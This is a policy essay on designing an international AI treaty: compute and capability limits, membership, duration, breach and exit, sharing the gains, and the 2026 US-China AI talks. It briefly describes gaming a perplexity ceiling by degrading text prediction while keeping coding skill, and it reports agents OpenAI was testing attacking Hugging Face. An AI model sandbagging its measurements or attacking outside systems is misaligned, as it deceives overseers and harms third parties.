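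More runs don't help if they all contain the same error. All 15 cases used a payoff of 3.2 for successful cheating. If it were 4, the agreement would fail in 11 cases instead of 7. A second model helps only if it is independent of the first. Gan's timings came from the AI Futures Project, so a result from Gan that supported Plan A would partly repeat the project's own judgement.

### Do scenario exercises improve decisions?

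Convergence Analysis' *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* recommends scenario planning because neither expertise in AI nor forecasting methods produce reliable predictions. That is a good reason to look for another method, but it doesn't show that scenario planning works.

Some of the evidence comes from experiments with students. Paul Schoemaker reported in 1993 that business students who built scenarios gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities, which helps because people's ranges are usually too narrow. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found in 2013 that scenario planning made management students less swayed by how a problem was worded. Ministers under pressure may not respond the same way as students solving set problems.

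Scenarios can make judgement worse too. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock found that experts who explored many scenarios raised the probabilities of so many outcomes that the total came to well over 100 per cent. Open-minded experts, who were normally the better forecasters, were the most affected. Analysts can partly correct for this by adjusting the probabilities to add up to 100 per cent.

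Evidence from real organisations is harder to interpret. In 2008, René Rohrbeck and Menes Etingue Kum rated how well large European companies prepared for the future, and in 2018 they reported that the best prepared were later 33 per cent more profitable than average. But well-run companies may simply do more planning of every kind. The AI Futures Project's experience with verification shows that writing a scenario can change a plan. The change looks sensible, but nobody yet knows whether it will lead to a better result.

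Researchers could at least measure whether these exercises find flaws in AI policies. They could give two groups of officials the same draft agreement, ask only one group to write the story of its adoption, and have independent reviewers count the serious problems each group found. They could also give a third group a simple model, such as the 15-case example, to see whether the two tests catch different mistakes.

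## Choosing the terms of an international agreement

A treaty on AI has to settle what it limits, who must join, how long it lasts, what would trigger renegotiation, who gets the gains, what happens after a breach and how a member can leave. These choices depend on one another. For example, a six-month pause needs far fewer members than a twenty-year one because fewer countries could catch up with the leaders within six months.

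### What to limit

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes a treaty that limits compute, the easiest thing to count. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues, who wrote the paper, work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that thinks superintelligence built with today's methods would probably cause human extinction. Their treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. These limits are fairly consistent with each other. If each chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 chips need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one.

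The upper threshold is strict. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations as the threshold allows, so no company could train another model like it. Companies could keep running models they already had.

Better algorithms would weaken a compute limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. To keep capability constant, the upper threshold would have to fall just as fast, and it would meet the lower one after about four years. They therefore want to ban research into better algorithms too, though they admit that banning research is normally a bad idea. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so interviews and whistleblowers could expose much of the cheating. A compute limit suits a period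 in which the best models need large clusters and few firms make the chips.

A limit on capability itself would not go out of date in this way, but people would have to agree how to measure it. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies set a ceiling on how far their models may surpass people, and raise it only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), their suggested yardstick came from Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist. It is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

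perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

where p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. A model that always gives the right word one chance in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower score.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's scores and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its actions. The last objection seems the most serious, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or running experiments without making it better at guessing the next word. A company near the ceiling would want a bad score, and could easily get one by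 making its model worse at predicting recipes and match reports while leaving its programming ability alone.

Governments that distrust each other would have the same argument with more at stake. A capability limit suits an agreement whose members let outsiders test their models in depth. A sensible combination is to require tests for models above a compute threshold and use the results to determine what developers may do with those models.

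Limits on use forbid particular acts without restricting chips or models. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons, as GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reported. Neither government gives up much by promising this, since neither wants a machine to start a nuclear war. The promise is also almost impossible to check, because the evidence is in each country's most secret systems. Use limits make most sense where the forbidden act would hurt whoever committed it, or where so many people have the technology that nobody could restrict its supply.

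### Who has to join

Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese pause would last perhaps a couple of years before somebody else did. MIRI wants a halt that lasts as long as safety requires, possibly decades, so it needs nearly every country to join. Under its proposal, the United States and China would start an Executive Council to run the treaty. Other countries would join because they understood the danger, because they wanted security and access to permitted AI, or because they feared sanctions. A small council can change the rules quickly, which matters when algorithms improve threefold in a year. But most members would have no vote on those rules, so a medium-sized country considering a limit on training should ask for a vote before it joins.

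A country that joins early takes a risk if others might not follow. Treaties often reduce this risk by taking effect only once enough countries have ratified. The Montreal Protocol needed 11 countries that together used two thirds of the world's ozone-depleting chemicals. An AI treaty could use shares of compute instead. Of the compute installed since 2022, the United States has 72 per cent and countries other than the United States and China have 18 per cent. A threshold of 80 per cent could therefore be met without China, so the clause should name both the United States and China as countries that must ratify.

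### How long it lasts and what reopens it

A treaty can run for a fixed term or until its members agree that the danger has passed. MIRI prefers to set conditions for ending it, such as a field of safety research with years of demonstrated success, agreement among experts that the methods work on superintelligence, and controls on misuse. These are reasonable, but a government that expects to win a race will judge them met sooner than its rival will, so the treaty would have to specify who decides.

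The effects of a fixed term depend mostly on what happens if the members can't agree when it ends. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, ran for ten years, was extended once for five, and expired in February 2026. If a treaty lapses unless it is renewed, a country that doesn't mind a race can demand concessions in return for renewing it. If the treaty continues by default, any country the old terms favour can block changes. A lapse is very dangerous if it leads to a race to superintelligence, though tolerable if the outcome is merely worse than having a treaty.

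Gan's calculation showed that growing compute can make an agreement unsafe even if the gap between the two countries' models stays the same, so measurements as well as dates should determine when the agreement is reviewed. At the rate of progress that Scher and colleagues cite, the computing needed for a given capability halves in under eight months, so an annual review would always be late. Sudden jumps in efficiency should trigger a separate review. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress in one step.

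If members of the Montreal Protocol can't reach consensus after a review, they can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. The new limits bind every member without another round of ratification. To add a new chemical, members have to ratify an amendment. An AI treaty could similarly let members lower a compute threshold by vote but require their fresh consent before it restricted a new kind of research.

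### Sharing the gains

Members can share money, access to models, chips or ownership. The choice depends mainly on whether the country providing these will still have a reason to do so later. Suppose a country promises a partner $1 billion a year, and each year there is a 20 per cent chance that the payments stop for good. The promise is worth $4 billion on average, even if it has no end date, so the partner should prefer $5 billion now. If the chance is 5 per cent, the promise is worth $19 billion.

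Ordinary trade partners can rely on yearly payments because they continue to need each other. A country that might soon stop needing its partners should expect to have to hand over something in advance that the recipient controls, such as a data centre on the recipient's soil that the supplier can't switch off. That conflicts with safety, because nobody else could shut the centre down if the recipient cheated. Shares in the companies would avoid this conflict, but their value would depend on the courts of the company's home country enforcing shareholders' rights.

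### Breach and exit

Enforcement of MIRI's treaty begins with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and members may escalate to disrupting a dangerous project. Smaller penalties should come first, because a government whose only possible response to a late report is to restart an AI race will probably do nothing. Barrett's point about the ozone treaty, that a threat is believable when carrying it out benefits the country that makes it, also applies here. Members could, for instance, divide a violator's allocation of new chips among themselves.

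The time available for a gradual response depends partly on whether countries keep their chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a state with existing chips could break out quickly, whereas rebuilding might take a decade or more if the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them. They would still keep the chips, because people could then go on using today's AI and governments might actually sign. This choice is a political judgement, and it makes the treaty depend much more on inspectors.

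The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave with three months' notice. North Korea gave notice in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. An easy exit persuades cautious countries to join, and does little harm if a departing member would need years to become dangerous. If it would need only months, an AI treaty should require longer notice, inspections throughout the notice period, and the return of chips that the member received for joining.

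### Getting the deal through at home

The political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a two-level game in a 1988 article, *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics*. Negotiators bargain with each other, and each must also win approval at home. Putnam called the deals that would get this approval a country's win-set. An agreement is possible only where the win-sets overlap.

Suppose the United States and China are dividing the advanced compute that a treaty allows. The American president would accept any American share of at least 50 per cent, and China's leaders would accept any American share up to 65 per cent. If the two sides agree on the midpoint, America gets 57.5 per cent. But the treaty needs the approval of two thirds of the Senate, and the senator whose vote is decisive wants at least 60 per cent.

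| Situation | Deals that can pass | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders alone decide | 50–65% | 57.5% |
| Deciding senator wants 60% | 60–65% | 62.5% |
| Deciding senator wants 70% | None | – |
| China also buys crops from that senator's state, who then accepts 62% | 62–65% | 63.5% |

A Senate that is hard to persuade helps the president bargain, up to a point, because the president can truthfully say that it would reject some of the terms China wants. If the Senate is slightly harder to persuade, it blocks the deal even though both leaders want it. China's leaders don't need to win a ratification vote, but they need the cooperation of the Party and the army, either of which might refuse to admit foreign inspectors.

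In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that spared developing countries. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol anyway but never submitted it for ratification. A president can avoid a Senate vote by making an executive agreement, as Barack Obama did with Iran in 2015, but the next president can then leave it, as Donald Trump did in 2018. An executive agreement can therefore work for a short confidence-building deal but not for an AI pause meant to last decades.

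Crops are a realistic side payment. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), the consultant George Chen suggests that farm trade is an easy place to build trust and would help Trump in agricultural states after the Republicans' midterm losses. But the two governments have so far kept farm trade and AI separate. According to CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, the Board of Trade they set up in May appears to cover only "non-sensitive goods", which leaves out chips and AI. This separation makes small trade deals easier to reach but gives up the chance to exchange soybeans for inspections.

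### Three proposals

| | MIRI's agreement | Forethought's AGI project | Gradual arms control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Postpone superintelligence | Build AGI jointly | Avoid accidents and build trust |
| What it limits | Training compute and research | Members' separate control of AGI | Nothing at first, then tests, then caps |
| Members | US and China, then nearly everyone | A coalition of democracies | Two rivals, then others |
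| Who decides | A small Executive Council | Governments with fixed, weighted votes | Each government, with a veto |
| Duration | Until conditions are met | A set term, then renegotiation | Each step stands alone |
| Benefits for others | Security and permitted AI | Large benefits and promises of sovereignty | Few |

MIRI's plan would require the most from governments. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead, exposing secrets to inspectors and creating powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. On the last point, they reply that superintelligence on the present path might leave between one and ten people in control. They also accept that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign. The plan's limits apply to training, but they say a treaty would also have to control how people run models once a model can do much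 of AI research itself, a point that is much closer now than when they wrote.

Forethought's proposal takes its interim structure from Intelsat, the organisation that built the first worldwide network of communications satellites. Temporary rules in 1964 gave the United States 61 per cent of Intelsat's ownership and votes. Permanent rules followed in 1973 and capped any member's vote at 40 per cent. So a leading country has agreed to a smaller say at a planned renegotiation. The precedent is limited because AGI might let the United States do without its partners, which satellites never did.

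William MacAskill argues that his proposal's exclusion of much of the world matters less than it seems. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people multiplies the number by a hundred million, while extending representation to all eight billion multiplies it by only eighty. This may be a fair measure of how many moral views are heard, but it doesn't address how the excluded countries would react. When a reporter asked on 16 November about an AI declaration that the United States had reportedly signed with nine other countries, China's foreign ministry objected to closed, exclusive circles drawn along ideological lines, according to 第一财经's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026). A joint project of democracies would be a far larger circle of this kind. Such a project suits a world in which China is too far behind to interfere. MacAskill also points out that fixed votes, which stop a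 country from gaining power by creating digital citizens, could become badly out of proportion to population over time.

Gradual arms control follows the Cold War pattern. The United States and the Soviet Union installed a hotline in 1963, agreed in 1971 to warn each other of nuclear accidents, limited some weapons in 1972 and let each other's inspectors visit missile sites only after 1987. Each step required little trust and made the next one easier. MIRI also proposes to begin in stages, with transparency measures long before any ban, so the two approaches differ mainly in how far and how quickly they would go. The weakness of the gradual approach is that it is slow. The Cold War powers took 24 years to get from the hotline to inspections.

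### Signing before anyone knows who will win

People who don't know whether they will be rich or poor have a reason to agree on insurance. Two countries in an AI race have a similar reason if neither knows which will win. Suppose the winner gets 100 and the loser nothing, and each country values an amount at its square root, so each extra unit matters less than the one before. With even odds, each country's expected value is 0.5 × 10 = 5. If both first agree that the winner will hand over 20, it rises to 0.5 × 8.94 + 0.5 × 4.47 = 6.7, so both should sign.

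A country that is 95 per cent sure of winning expects a payoff of 9.5 without the agreement and 8.7 with it, so it refuses. In this example the leader signs only while its chance of winning is below 81 per cent. Waiting until it is clearer who will win can therefore prevent a deal that would have suited everyone. Scher and colleagues also favour acting quickly because chips spread, secret sites may appear, and nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous.

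Signing early doesn't solve the commitment problem, because the winner will still want to keep the 20. An early agreement on gains is most valuable if the parties exchange something immediately, such as stakes in each other's AI companies. Uncertainty has also fallen. Most of the world's AI compute is on American soil, so the US government may already think its odds are above 81 per cent. Many smaller questions remain open, including which company will lead and which party will govern when AGI arrives, and this uncertainty might support early agreements within a country.

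One argument against fixing terms early is that people know least at the beginning. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, recognised as nuclear powers only the five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967. Its members made it permanent in 1995. India, which the treaty would have permanently barred from having nuclear weapons, never joined. MacAskill favours interim rules for a similar reason. He argues that designing a government for a world with AGI is very hard, and that people will do it better after more thought and with AGI's help. But the members that are strongest when the terms are renegotiated will have the most say in the new rules, so postponing the decision also favours those that expect to become more powerful.

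Countries can fix a share of the gains, inspection rights and a voting procedure early, while they are still unsure who will benefit. They should leave thresholds and lists of banned research easy to change.

### Where the talks stand

The United States and China are at the hotline stage. In New York in September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first AI dialogue within the two countries' formal trade talks, according to China's Commerce Ministry in 央视新闻's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. 信報's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reported that Bessent wanted rules for runaway AI agents and for attacks by non-state groups.

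Trump and Xi then agreed to a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House announced that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the Chinese state agency's account of the agreement, calls it AI and says the next round will be in November. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would qualify. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* adds that the governments haven't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This attack would make a good test case. The governments could write down whether such an attack qualifies, which office must report it, and how soon.

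Xi and Trump have described their aims differently. According to Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), Xi called in September for people to keep control of AI and for joint action against its misuse, and Trump agreed that the two countries should keep talking. Trump was also reluctant to add guardrails that might cause the United States to lose its lead (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). On 10 November Bessent said in a speech that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

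Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. It is unclear whether officials held the planned November round, and neither government has announced an exchange of testing methods. The only reported result on AI came from Bessent, who said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That goes beyond the nuclear promise of 2024. But Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports no military pledge, only Xi's general call to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the pledge would work.

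Competition continued in the same week. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions, including those on data centres abroad where Chinese customers can rent computing power. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

China also wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, a position its foreign ministry repeated in September, as reported in Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to review evidence on AI each year, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to every member state. It scheduled the Dialogue's first meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can make binding decisions, and the panel's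 mandate excludes military AI. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members over American objections.

The panel could still be useful to a treaty. If members had to review a compute limit whenever algorithms improved by a certain amount, they would need someone whom both the US and Chinese governments trusted to confirm the improvement. The Dialogue gives countries without AI companies one of their few chances to ask for a share of the gains. The bilateral talks matter far more for a limit on training, because they include the two governments that would have to stop.

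### Terms for a slow future and a fast one

A slow, widely shared future and a fast, concentrated one call for nearly opposite treaties. In the first, many countries have similar models and the effects take decades. In the second, one or two projects approach superintelligence within a few years.

| Term | Slow and widely shared | Fast and concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | Dangerous uses, with tests before release | Large training runs and some research |
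| Members | As many countries as possible | US, China and chip-making countries first |
| Duration | Fixed term, renewable | Until named conditions are met |
| Review | Every few years | Every few months and after any sudden advance |
| Gains | Trade, taxes and aid | Assets that change hands at the start |
| Breach | Penalties that rise step by step | A response agreed in advance |
| Leaving | Easy, with notice | Slow, and under inspection throughout |

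In the slow scenario, a cap on compute would do a lot of harm and add little safety, because dozens of countries could train a capable model and most of them would be using it in hospitals and factories. Governments would have time to build agreements in stages, as they did in the Cold War, starting with a hotline. In the fast scenario, the race would end before they had set up the hotline. The one advantage is that AI development would be concentrated in fewer places, so fewer governments would have to agree and inspectors would have fewer sites to monitor.

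One argument for starting with a strict treaty is that countries can relax it later, but they can't undo a superintelligence's escape from control. However, strict rules create groups that benefit from them. If a council of two governments decided who could train AI, it would have an incentive to conclude that the danger remained, even after thirty years.

One answer is to agree now on terms for slow AI progress and include terms for fast progress in the same treaty, to take effect when independent tests show, for example, that AI can do most AI research unaided. By then one country may be ahead and want to ignore the clause, but this will be harder if inspectors have already counted its chips and several countries hold the stakes and data centres that the treaty promised them. A medium-sized country can't make the large powers sign such a clause, but it can make access to its land, electricity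 and chip purchases conditional on participation in the chip count.
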